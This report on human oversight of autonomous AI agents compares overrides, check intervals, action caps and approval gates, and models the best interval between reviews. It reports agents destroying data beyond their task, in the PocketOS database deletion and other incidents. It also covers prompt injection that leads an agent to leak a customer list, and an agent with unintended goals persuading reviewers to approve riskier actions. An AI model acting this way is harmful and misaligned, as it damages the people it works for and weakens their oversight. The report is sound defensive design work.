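# Mandatory human override and oversight intervals in autonomous AI systems: design options and their limits

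## What a mandatory human check is and what it protects against

A mandatory human check requires an AI system to stop at a set point until a person has reviewed its work and allowed it to continue. It applies mainly to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can edit files, send messages, pay invoices and delete records for hours without supervision. A check lets a person see what the agent is doing and change it before the task is finished.

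### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same cycle. A language model reads the task and the current state and proposes an action, which here means one use of a tool, such as running a command or changing a record. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) calls this cycle the agentic loop and finds it in both coding agents and personal assistants. Since every action has to pass through the harness before it reaches the outside world, the harness is the obvious place to put a stop.

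AI agents can now work for hours without anyone watching. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional page, an engineer at the software company Cognition recalls waking to find that the agent had worked for eight hours straight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a 30-hour job, writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check.

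The hours between checks differ from the "time horizons" reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which measure task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may do a full day of human work in two hours between checks.

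### Four instruments

Suppose a company has a customer database of 200,000 records, full of duplicates and outdated addresses. At 10 p.m. an employee tells an agent to merge the duplicates, correct the addresses and remove former customers, then goes home, leaving the agent to work until 6 a.m.

An *override* is a human's power to pause, stop or redirect a system, or to undo what it has done. Here, the engineer on call could log in at half past one, stop the agent, tell it to leave the German accounts alone, and reverse the last hundred merges.

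An *oversight interval* is the longest time an agent may work before a human must review it and renew its permission. If a company sets the interval at two hours, an agent that starts at 10 p.m. stops at midnight and waits for the review.

An *action cap* limits how much the agent may do before it must stop and wait for a human. The company might allow 5,000 changed records or $200 of computing, whichever comes first.

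An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must wait for a human to approve or reject a particular action. With a gate on deletions, the agent can run merges all night but must wait for a person before removing a customer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar split, in which the agent reads and searches without asking, notifies the user when it edits a file so that the user can undo the change, and waits for explicit approval before deleting data.

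An override works only if a person chooses to use it, whereas an interval, a cap or a gate takes effect whether or not anybody is paying attention. With an override alone, the agent continues by default, and stopping it requires someone to be awake, notice a problem and decide to act. A company with nobody watching overnight therefore has no oversight during those hours, even if its stop button works well. With an interval, the agent stops unless somebody acts, much as a train with a dead man's pedal stops unless the driver keeps pressing it.

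Mandatory checks also differ in whom they bind. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) counts five permission settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranging from asking before anything dangerous to no gates at all. A gate that the user can switch off binds only the agent. A check can bind employees too if their organisation sets it through rules that individual projects cannot change, which some harnesses allow, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems.

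### What "minimum" means

A minimum level of oversight sets a maximum time between checks, which causes confusion. If a rule says a human must check the agent at least every two hours, the company may still check every ten minutes. Read literally, "a minimum interval of two hours" would mean that nobody may check again until two hours have passed.

An oversight interval can also mean the minimum length of a review, set so that nobody approves two hours of work in three seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar controls but sets no minimum length. It would have companies track dwell time (how long a reviewer spends on an item) and cap each reviewer's load. If the load exceeds the cap, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

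Requiring both a minimum frequency and a minimum length for checks limits how many agents one reviewer can cover. If every agent needs a check every two hours and every check must take at least ten minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else can cover at most twelve agents.

### Where the check sits among forms of supervision

The usual ways of supervising an agent are to approve each action, to watch and step in, or to review the work afterwards. Approving every action gives the most control but scales worst, and people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, with more of them where an action is risky or hard to reverse. Watching depends on the person paying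 attention, and reviewing afterwards comes too late to prevent a harmful action.

A periodic check halts the system, as approval does, but the reviewer judges finished work, as in later review. The reviewer judges each batch of work before letting the next one start.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, offers a finer scale that sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. In the database example, the user is the employee.

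| Level | User's role | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction; can pause the agent but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers, such as missing passwords or sign-off on consequential actions |
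| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs; has an emergency off-switch and no other control |

The database agent with only a stop button is at level 5. A gate on deletions lowers it to level 4. An oversight interval fits the scale less neatly, because the agent works at level 5 between checks and the reviewer becomes something like a consultant at each one. The essay's main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, still applies. The company can require more human involvement without changing the model or its tools.

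At Level 4, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and the essay leaves open how it could do so reliably. Checks at fixed intervals do not depend on that judgement. However, they occur equally often whether the agent spends eight hours merging flawlessly or doing damage, which is a reason to combine them with reviews that respond to events. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines checkpoints fixed in advance with reviews that the coordinating software requests during the run, for instance when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual.

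### The hazards

**Compounding mistakes.** If one action in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the rest, a run of a thousand actions has only about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. Later actions can also build on earlier mistakes. Suppose that at 10:40 p.m. the database agent starts treating any two records with the same phone number as the same person, even though families share phone numbers. At 2,000 merges an hour, a reviewer at midnight would find about 2,700 merges that followed this rule. By 6 a.m. there would be nearly 15,000, and the agent would have used them to "correct" addresses. Periodic checks are most useful against this kind of mistake because they limit how much work can rest on one error, provided that the reviewer spots it.

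**Runaway loops and bills.** An agent can retry a failing command indefinitely, or start helper agents that start more helpers, because nothing in the loop itself makes it end. Zhou and colleagues describe how production harnesses therefore limit steps, spending, running time and the depth of such chains. Even a successful run can be expensive. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 agents without active human intervention and spent $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about ten dollars a session, which is too little to notice on its own. Carlini got a working compiler, but a stuck agent could spend as much and produce nothing. A reviewer will usually recognise a loop quickly, but an action cap will stop it sooner and without needing a person.

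An agent can misread an instruction. The employee asked the agent to remove customers "who have gone", meaning closed accounts, but the agent might take it to mean anyone without an order in the past year. It would then remove the wrong customers without triggering an error message. A human check has an advantage here because the reviewer can ask the employee what the words meant. An early look at the plan, or at the first fifty proposed removals, is more useful than a thorough review at dawn. Small requests need this check too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

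**Instructions planted by a third party.** Agents read text that outsiders wrote, and a model may treat some of it as an order. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. In the database, the text could sit in the notes field of a customer record. A check limits how long the agent can work for the outsider, and a reviewer may well notice an action that nobody at the company requested, such as an email to an unknown address. If that email contained the customer list, though, the check came too late to prevent the theft. The reviewer should read the harness's log of actions as well as the agent's own summary, since the planted text may have influenced the summary.

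**Unintended goals.** An agent may pursue an aim that neither its user nor its developer intended. A check gives people a chance to withdraw the agent's permission, which helps if the reviewer can tell that something is wrong. But an agent with its own aim, unlike one that has made an ordinary mistake, may have a stake in the outcome of the review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that such an agent would gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier and riskier actions. A check alone gives less assurance against this hazard than against the other four.

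### Two gaps

A check catches only what the reviewer can see. In the database, wrongly merging two different people called Maria Santos looks the same as a correct merge, with one fewer duplicate and no errors. A reviewer who reads "3,900 duplicates merged" can't tell that this happened. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to compare a sample of merges with independent evidence, such as old invoices.

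Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks that much apparent success with long unattended runs is of this kind. Gorman, a software trainer, says that mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults to check whether their tests detect them, usually shows a high probability that the code is broken without its owners realising. This is a practitioner's opinion. Gorman's broader claim, that reliable long runs are highly improbable, is hard to reconcile with the 30-hour Fermat job, where a computer can verify every step. The narrower worry about unnoticed faults is more plausible for work like the database, where no such verifier exists.

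A reviewer who sees the harm must also be able to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes mostly a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and a practical way to change the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes an audit that follows an action through the approval step to check, among other things, whether a rejection blocks every path by which the action could proceed. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit. This is a single case, with no estimate of how common the fault is, but the audit takes few resources and any company could run it.

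The other gap is a single irreversible action taken between checks, which even a perfect reviewer would see too late to stop. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and deleted the production database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* carries the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane, who said the deletion took one call to the cloud provider, Railway.

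TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains why one call was enough to cause the loss. Railway's interface required no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's credentials gave it access beyond the test environment. Crane gave more weight to these arrangements than to the model's decision. That autumn, an agent with access to the production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

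No workable interval between human checks would have saved the PocketOS database. The agent deleted it in nine seconds, so it could have finished between checks even if a human had checked every minute. An approval gate on deletions would have required a person to approve the deletion first, and backups stored elsewhere would have made the mistake much easier to repair.

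## What to count: time, actions, money or consequences

An oversight interval is measured in time, while an action cap can be set in model calls, commands, dollars or changed records. Each type of limit restricts a different kind of harm, and an agent can stay far below a limit in one unit while doing a lot of damage measured in another. The PocketOS deletion took a single inexpensive command, so it would have passed any ordinary cap on model calls, commands or dollars.

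### Clock time

Time is the easiest unit to explain and to audit. The harness records when the agent started and halts it after a set period. A manager then knows how old the last review can be, but not how much work the agent has done since.

The database agent merges 2,000 records an hour, so a two-hour interval allows 4,000 merges. If the company switches to a model that works twice as fast, the same interval allows 8,000. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, from the documentation of an open-source tool for running coding agents, describes a default that gives a fast model more turns than a slow one within the same time limit. That makes sense for getting work done, but the oversight interval should be shorter for a faster agent.

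A time limit must also specify whether it counts working time or clock time. Docker's *Budget*, a page on limits in the company's agent software, describes a limit that counts only the time the agents spend working, so the allowance doesn't run out while they wait for the user. An oversight interval should probably use clock time. An agent that sits idle from Friday evening to Monday morning uses none of its working time, but the data and the employee's wishes may have changed over the weekend.

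Docker's software checks its limits only between turns and does not interrupt a running command. If an agent with a ten-minute limit starts an hour-long script in the ninth minute, the run lasts over an hour.

### Turns and tool calls

Many agent toolkits count turns instead. OpenAI's *Runner*, a reference page for its Agents SDK, defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. Anthropic uses much the same definition in its Agent SDK and gives the example of an agent fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports that they pass in the fourth. That makes four turns but five actions. A two-turn limit would have ended the run before the edit.

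The gap can be much wider. TanStack's *maxIterations* warns that one turn can contain many parallel tool calls and suggests a separate check to limit them. The terms also vary in meaning. OpenAI's *Running agents* also describes a complete run, with all its model calls, as a single turn in the conversation with the user. LangChain's LangGraph toolkit counts "supersteps", rounds in which one or more parts of a workflow run. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked LangChain's forum what used up the limit, and another user answered from the source code. A company that writes "25 steps" into a policy should find out what its software counts as a step.

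Counting tool calls is better, since each one is an action, but an action can be any size. The database agent can use one call to correct a single address or to run a script that rewrites all 200,000 records. Capping turns or tool calls limits how many times the agent decides what to do next, so it works well for stopping loops but poorly for limiting damage.

Even loops are hard to recognise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a hard limit on steps, for example 50, and a detector that compares each action with recent ones. The book's sample detector ends the run when the same command with the same inputs appears twice in the last five actions. It would stop Anthropic's test-fixing agent just after the tests passed, because the agent's first and fifth actions both run the tests. A developer can loosen the setting, but then real loops run longer.

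### Computing and money

Toolkits usually measure computing in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The count includes reading as well as acting, so an agent can use a million tokens reading contracts without changing anything, or delete a database with a few hundred. Token use also grows faster as a run goes on, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 10 turns use 55,000 tokens and 100 turns use about 5 million. A developer who bases a token cap on a short test will therefore find that long tasks reach it sooner than expected.

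A spending cap converts tokens into dollars and may add charges for tools. Money is the best unit for preventing runaway bills because it measures what the company wants to limit. But Anthropic's software compares spending with the cap only after each model response, so the total can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any sub-agents spend before they stop. Docker's software can also undercount spending, because a model without a listed price, such as one a company runs on its own machines, adds nothing to the total, although the software displays a warning.

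These caps limit the cost of running an agent but not the payments it makes. An agent that handles invoices could send $50,000 to the wrong supplier while using a few cents of computing, so it also needs a separate cap on payments.

### Records and irreversible actions

The number of changed records tracks harm more closely than the number of actions does. A database can report how many rows a command altered, so a cap of 5,000 records works as well for one large script as for 5,000 single edits. The check has to come before the change is final. In many databases, the tool can make the change provisionally, read the count, and cancel the change if it would exceed the cap. The company has to build this check itself, because the maker of a general toolkit can't know what counts as a record in somebody else's database. Records also differ in importance, so altering the one record that controls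 who can log in may be more serious than a routine correction of 5,000 postcodes.

For irreversible actions, the cap should usually be zero without approval, which makes it an approval gate. The hard part is then deciding which actions to count. Some should count only in combination with others. *Agent-Native Applications* gives the example of a database read that is acceptable on its own but may be part of a leak if a message to an outsider follows it.

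### Counting across sub-agents

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute for 30 minutes takes 600 actions. Ten such agents working in parallel take 6,000. If each has its own cap of 600, all ten comply, but together they take ten times as many actions as the company meant to allow. With one budget of 600 for the whole group, each agent gets 60 actions on average, and the group has to stop after three minutes.

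Docker's software treats a named budget as a single shared total, because separate allowances would let a run spend its maximum multiplied by the number of sub-agents. Anthropic's spending cap also covers sub-agents. Once total spending reaches the cap, the agent can't start new sub-agents, and the software stops any still running in the background.

Some systems limit how deeply agents can delegate, which is a weak substitute for a shared total. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* for the code editor VS Code lists an optional setting that lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep. If every agent started three, that would allow 363 sub-agents. The app-building service Bubble has a similar limit on workflows that start other workflows. According to its manual, with a depth limit of 10, one workflow can still create 1,000 records by scheduling 1,000 others, because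 all of them are at depth one.

*Agent-Native Applications* includes a sample specification that combines several units. The coordinating agent may make 25 tool calls and start three sub-agents, with delegation at most two levels deep. The whole application is limited to $1.00, 180 seconds and 40 model calls. If the coordinator and three sub-agents share those calls equally, each gets ten. Combining limits takes little effort and partly offsets each unit's weaknesses, because a runaway group of agents has to stay below every limit.

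### Default limits in current software

Some widely used toolkits have no limit unless a developer sets one. OpenAI's has a default limit of ten turns, according to a copy of the version 0.6.0 reference hosted by Tessl.

| Software | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns (version 0.6.0) | The run ends with an error, unless the developer has prepared a final answer for this case |
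| Claude Agent SDK | None; the developer can cap turns and dollars | The run ends with an error result |
| Docker's agent software | No budget; the user can cap dollars, tokens and working time | The run stops, and the user must edit the configuration to raise the limit |
| VS Code | 25 requests | The editor asks the user whether to continue |

Most of these limits are meant to control costs and loops by ending the run. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the last results after a run hit its turn limit, even though the agent seemed to have done part of the work. nirgi describes the same worry about LangGraph. A human check should instead pause the run so that the reviewer can let it continue.

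Two forum posts can't show how common this is, but developers have a clear reason to set a limit high if reaching it destroys work. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* attributes the error mostly to infinite loops but notes that complex workflows can also trigger it. The example in LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. Losing the work is avoidable. For example, Anthropic's toolkit gives each session an identifier that developers can use to resume it with its history intact.

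The prompt in VS Code comes closest to a periodic check, because it pauses the agent and asks a person, but that person can click without reading anything. Users can also reduce other kinds of interruption. GitHub (2026) announced a preview of an Autopilot setting for VS Code in which agents approve their own actions and keep working until the task is complete.

### Who may reset the count

How much a cap limits an agent depends on when its count resets. Docker's software adds up spending over a whole session, because a 50-cent limit that reset with every message would limit very little. The count returns to zero in a new session. Anthropic's toolkit has different reset rules for turns and spending. If a user's message is waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the software starts a new turn for that message and restarts the turn count. Spending keeps adding up until someone clears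 the conversation, so the spending cap is the firmer limit in a long conversation.

For a mandatory check, only a completed review should reset the count. A new message, restart, session or sub-agent should leave it unchanged. The agent must have no way to reset the count, which depends partly on where it is kept. Letting the employee who assigned the task reset it is also doubtful, since that person wants the task finished. Docker's software makes some resets harder than others. At the iteration limit, the user can choose to continue, but after a budget runs out, the user has to edit the configuration. Editing a file is slower than clicking a button and harder to do by reflex. A company could go further and let only the reviewer make that edit.

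Some counts should not reset after a review. A reviewer who renews a $200 cap four times has allowed $1,000 in total, so the task also needs an overall limit.

### Sorting actions by risk

Caps treat all actions of one kind alike. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a split similar to the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, based on an action's impact and how easily someone can reverse it. The agent acts freely, acts and notifies an operator, or waits for approval. In the database, the agent could correct a postcode freely, merge two records and notify an operator, and wait for approval before removing a customer.

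Reporting after the fact suits only actions that someone can still undo when the report arrives. At 2,000 merges an hour, it also produces too many reports to read individually, so the agent would have to send summaries, and a summary can hide the one merge that went wrong. One remedy is to combine the groups with a cap. The agent might merge 500 records and report them, then need approval for the next 500.

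Sorting by type of action is also crude. Microsoft's default settings for VS Code require approval for a list of terminal commands, including those that delete files, stop programs or change access rights. The same command can delete a scratch file or a customer archive, so both deletions wait for a human. This is cautious, but every unnecessary request takes some of the user's attention. VS Code therefore has an experimental feature in which an AI model labels each command awaiting approval as safe, needing caution or needing careful review. The label may help a hurried user if it's correct.

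### The escalation rule

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines several of these ideas in one rule. An agent should escalate, meaning stop and ask a human, if any of these conditions holds:

- The estimated probability of success is below a threshold.
- The action is on a list of irreversible actions.
- The cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own.

Suppose the threshold is 90% and the spending limit is $200. A merge with a 97% estimated chance of being right goes ahead. Removing a customer is on the irreversible list, so it goes to a human even if the estimate is 99.9%. The rule's best feature is that any one condition is enough to require human review, so an overconfident estimate can't release an action on that list.

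The cost condition should apply to the running total. If it applies to each action separately, an agent can make a thousand payments of $100 without asking anyone.

**Who estimates success?** The simplest design asks the agent itself. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out the best threshold for that case. If the agent acts, the expected loss is the chance of an error times its cost. If it asks, the loss is the reviewer's time. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever the chance of success is below

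1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the agent should ask for a review whenever its chance of success is below 95%. This rule works only if the agent's estimates are accurate. If it overstates its chances by four percentage points, it will act without review whenever the true chance is at least 91%. At a true chance of 92%, skipping the review saves $5 of a reviewer's time but loses an average of $8 to errors.

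The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. For an error that costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.95%, and the agent would have to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. An agent's estimates are probably not that precise, which is a good reason to handle the most serious actions with a list.

The formula also assumes that asking always leads to the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption in a model where a junior agent can hand its task to a more senior one. Its threshold is

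reliability of the helper − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of finishing alone ÷ cost of an error).

With the same $5 and $100, and almost no work left, the threshold is 93% if the helper is right 98% of the time and 75% if the helper is right 80% of the time. So the best threshold depends on who is on duty and how much of the task remains, and a fixed figure such as 90% can only be a rough compromise. The formula compares asking now with never asking, but not with asking a little later.

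In *LEASH* (2026), a weak agent that operates a computer hands difficult tasks to a stronger agent. The system scores the weak agent's uncertainty without using probabilities, and sets the handoff threshold so that a chosen share of tasks crosses it. A company could use the same method to match the number of review requests to its reviewers' hours.

The share has to be measured across tasks, because one uncertain action is enough to trigger a handover. If 1% of actions crossed the threshold independently, about 40% of 50-action tasks would cross it at least once. The method still depends on the agent being uncertain when it is wrong, so an agent that has confidently misread its instructions gets a low uncertainty score and continues without a handover.

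If the agent decides which of its own actions are irreversible, the rule again depends on the judgement it was supposed to check. A separate model may catch some of the agent's mistakes. Microsoft has built such an option for VS Code, in which a model assesses the risk of each tool call and the editor prompts the user about any call the model does not approve. The model's mistakes will at worst waste people's time if it can only add requests for approval, but they may let an irreversible action through if it can also waive them.

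A written list is more predictable. *Agent-Native Applications* points out that software can usually enforce fixed permissions and numerical budgets exactly, but that enforcing limits that need judgement about context is still an open problem. The list can't just name commands, though, because whether an action is reversible depends on the system around it. At PocketOS it depended on where the backups were, which the agent could hardly have known from the command.

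The engineers who run a system are best placed to list its irreversible actions, and they should revise the list whenever the backups change. An action should count as irreversible until someone has shown that it can be undone. For a deletion, that means restoring the data in a test.

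## How long the interval should be

A list of irreversible actions deals with harm that a company can name in advance. For the rest of the agent's work, the company has to decide how much may happen between one check and the next. It can start from the chance that something goes wrong in that stretch. If each action is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is

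1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001, the chance is about 5% for 50 actions and 45% for 600. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute gets through 50 in two and a half minutes and 600 in half an hour. To keep the chance below 10%, the company would have to stop it every 105 actions, or about every five minutes.

Many companies stop their agents much sooner than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 deployed systems run at most ten steps before someone intervenes. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the chance of a harmful action in ten steps is only about 1%, so these companies either expect far more errors or fear expensive ones.

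Checking more often mainly reduces how long each error goes on doing harm. The total number of errors stays roughly the same, because each shorter interval is less likely to contain an error but there are more intervals. The company therefore can't choose the interval from the chance of an error alone. It has to weigh the harm errors do between reviews against the cost of the reviews.

### The interval that costs least

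Suppose a review costs c dollars and errors arrive at random, λ of them an hour. Each error does harm at a rate of h dollars an hour until the next check, which always finds it and stops it. If the company checks every T hours, it pays c/T an hour for reviews. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it lasts for half the interval on average and does hT/2 dollars of harm. The total cost per hour is

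c/T + λhT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(λh)).

In the database example, a bad rule for matching duplicates might spoil 2,000 merges an hour. If each costs 20 cents to find and undo, h is $400 an hour. With a review cost of $20 and one such bad rule every ten hours (λ = 0.1), the best interval is one hour.

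| Interval | Cost of reviews per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $80 | $5 | $85 |
| 30 minutes | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| 1 hour | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 2 hours | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 4 hours | $5 | $80 | $85 |

An interval that is twice too long or twice too short adds only 25% to the minimum cost. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the error rate, a company that misjudges the rate by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two. A rough estimate of the error rate is therefore good enough, but a guess may not be. If the company is wrong about the rate by a factor of a hundred, its interval is off by a factor of ten and it pays about five times the minimum.

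### Faster agents

If the same agent runs ten times faster, it makes ten times as many errors an hour, and each error spoils ten times as many records an hour. With λ = 1 and h = $4,000, the best interval falls from an hour to six minutes, but the best number of merges between checks is still 2,000.

There is a good argument for limiting the number of actions between reviews rather than the time. If the company switches to a model that works ten times as fast, a cap of 2,000 merges remains right, but a one-hour limit would become ten times too long without warning.

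Some harm, however, grows with time. If the agent puts the customer list on a public web page, the damage depends on how long the page stays up, not on how many records the agent merges. A faster agent then raises only the error rate, so the best interval is 19 minutes instead of six. A cap of 2,000 merges would also fail badly on its own if the agent published the list and then sat idle, since it might never reach the cap. The company should therefore keep a time limit as well.

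Reviewers don't get faster when the agent does. If the agent waits ten minutes for each of ten reviews, the reviews add 1 hour and 40 minutes to the time it needs for 20,000 merges. The slow agent then takes 11 hours and 40 minutes instead of 10 hours, and the fast one takes 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of one hour. An agent that works ten times faster finishes only about four times sooner, so the company will be tempted to lengthen the interval. Making errors rarer or reviews quicker would be a better way to save time.

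### When an error only means doing the work again

In some tasks a mistake does no outside harm, and the only loss is repeated work. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the best interval for this case. A piece of software checks the agent after every k steps. If any step was wrong, the agent goes back to the last successful check and repeats the whole stretch. When a check costs as much as c calls to the model and each step fails with a small probability ε, the best k is about

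√(c/ε).

This is the same square-root law without the 2, so the interval is shorter by a factor of √2. In the hourly formula, an error causes losses only in the part of the interval after it, which is half on average. Here the agent also repeats the correct steps before the error, which doubles the average loss. The paper compares its result with the Young–Daly rule, which engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its state. That rule keeps the 2 because a crash, unlike a wrong answer, interrupts the computation immediately.

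Zhao and colleagues tested the law on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The intervals that minimized total calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted, so the best interval doubled each time the number of calls per check quadrupled. The checker was a program that never made a mistake, whereas a person reading a log can miss errors, especially when tired.

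Their result for checks of varying cost is more useful for human review. If the cost of a check is strictly proportional to the amount of work it covers, the best policy is to check every step. The only reason to check less often is the fixed part of the cost, which the company pays however little there is to read.

The same holds for the hourly formula. Suppose $5 of the $20 cost of a review covers interrupting the reviewer and reopening the task, and $15 covers reading an hour's work. The company pays for the reading however often it schedules reviews, so only the $5 belongs in the formula, and the best interval drops from an hour to 30 minutes. A tool that helps reviewers get started quickly is worth more than it looks because it makes frequent checks affordable.

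### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) observed people checking agents' work before building a model of when they should check it. Eight participants each supervised five tasks on existing agents, including booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of one task and checked the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said that checking every step would be worse than doing the job without an agent.

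Most reviews followed the same pattern, which the researchers call confirm, diagnose, correct, redo. Participants compared the final result with what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. Out of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error.

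The scheduling model assigns a time to each part of this pattern. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the result there to the expected time to deal with a mistake, which consists of inspecting each step up to the first bad one and redoing the work from there. It leaves out the time to explain the correction, because the user has to explain it no matter when the mistake is found. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the schedule that takes the least of the user's time.

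The model rests on four assumptions:

- The output is clearly right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well and has to read from the beginning.
- An uncorrected mistake spoils the steps after it.
- If the current step is right, so are all the earlier ones.

The last of these would be risky for the database, because a customer table can look fine at midnight and still contain a wrong merge from half past ten.

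The researchers then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Of the participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, and most disagreed that the checks disrupted the task. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at.

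Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when it came late.

The experiment probably overstates the saving for an ordinary run. The researchers planted an error in every trial behind the 13.54% figure, but in a run without errors an extra check only takes up time. They also set the agent's accuracy at 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would have finished only about a third of its tasks without a mistake. In their simulation of a 16-step editing task, an agent with 99% accuracy per step needs only one check, at the end.

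That last result follows from counting only the user's time. A check at the end is fine when an agent fills a shopping cart that nobody has paid for yet, but not when it sends emails as it goes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work study mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

Another of their simulations suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact position. Checking at random steps, at the best frequency, took only slightly longer than following the model's schedule. A company without good data on each step can probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

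### Equal or unequal gaps

The hourly formula gives equal intervals because it treats every hour alike. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider a project in which the agent has only partial information about what the person wants. The longer the agent works alone, the further it drifts from the person's intention. Each review also takes more effort than the last because the draft keeps growing. With a fixed number of reviews, the best schedule has gaps between reviews that never shrink, so the person checks often at the beginning and less often later. Their tests on literature reviews and websites supported this.

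The gaps are unequal because later reviews take more effort. If the reviewer reads only what the agent has done since the last check, the effort need not rise, and the same model gives roughly equal gaps. Early checks still make sense for the database, though, because they can catch a misread instruction before the agent has acted on it many times.

Errors may also cluster, which would make a constant λ too simple. A wrong claim stays in the text the agent is working from and can lead to further mistakes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether past errors help predict later ones, using 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors and a separate benchmark with 9,017 decisions. In both, a statistical model that used recent errors predicted new ones better than a similar model that ignored them. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and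 their error labels for the coding sessions are provisional, but the result supports checking sooner after a mistake. If the error rate temporarily quadruples, the square-root formula halves the interval.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested different intervals on a coding agent, with a second AI model reading the agent's recent steps and giving it advice. The agent first ran alone on 300 software bugs and fixed 145. It then ran again with a check every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the bugs it had previously failed to fix, it succeeded 23.87% of the time with a check every 3 steps and 14.19% with one every 15. On the bugs it had already fixed, it succeeded at least 88.28% of the time at every interval. Frequent checks therefore helped mainly on the bugs the agent had failed to fix alone, and they used about 50% more computing on the others.

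Some of the change from the first run may be luck, since an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time. The comparison between 3 and 15 steps is better evidence because it uses the same bugs under both schedules.

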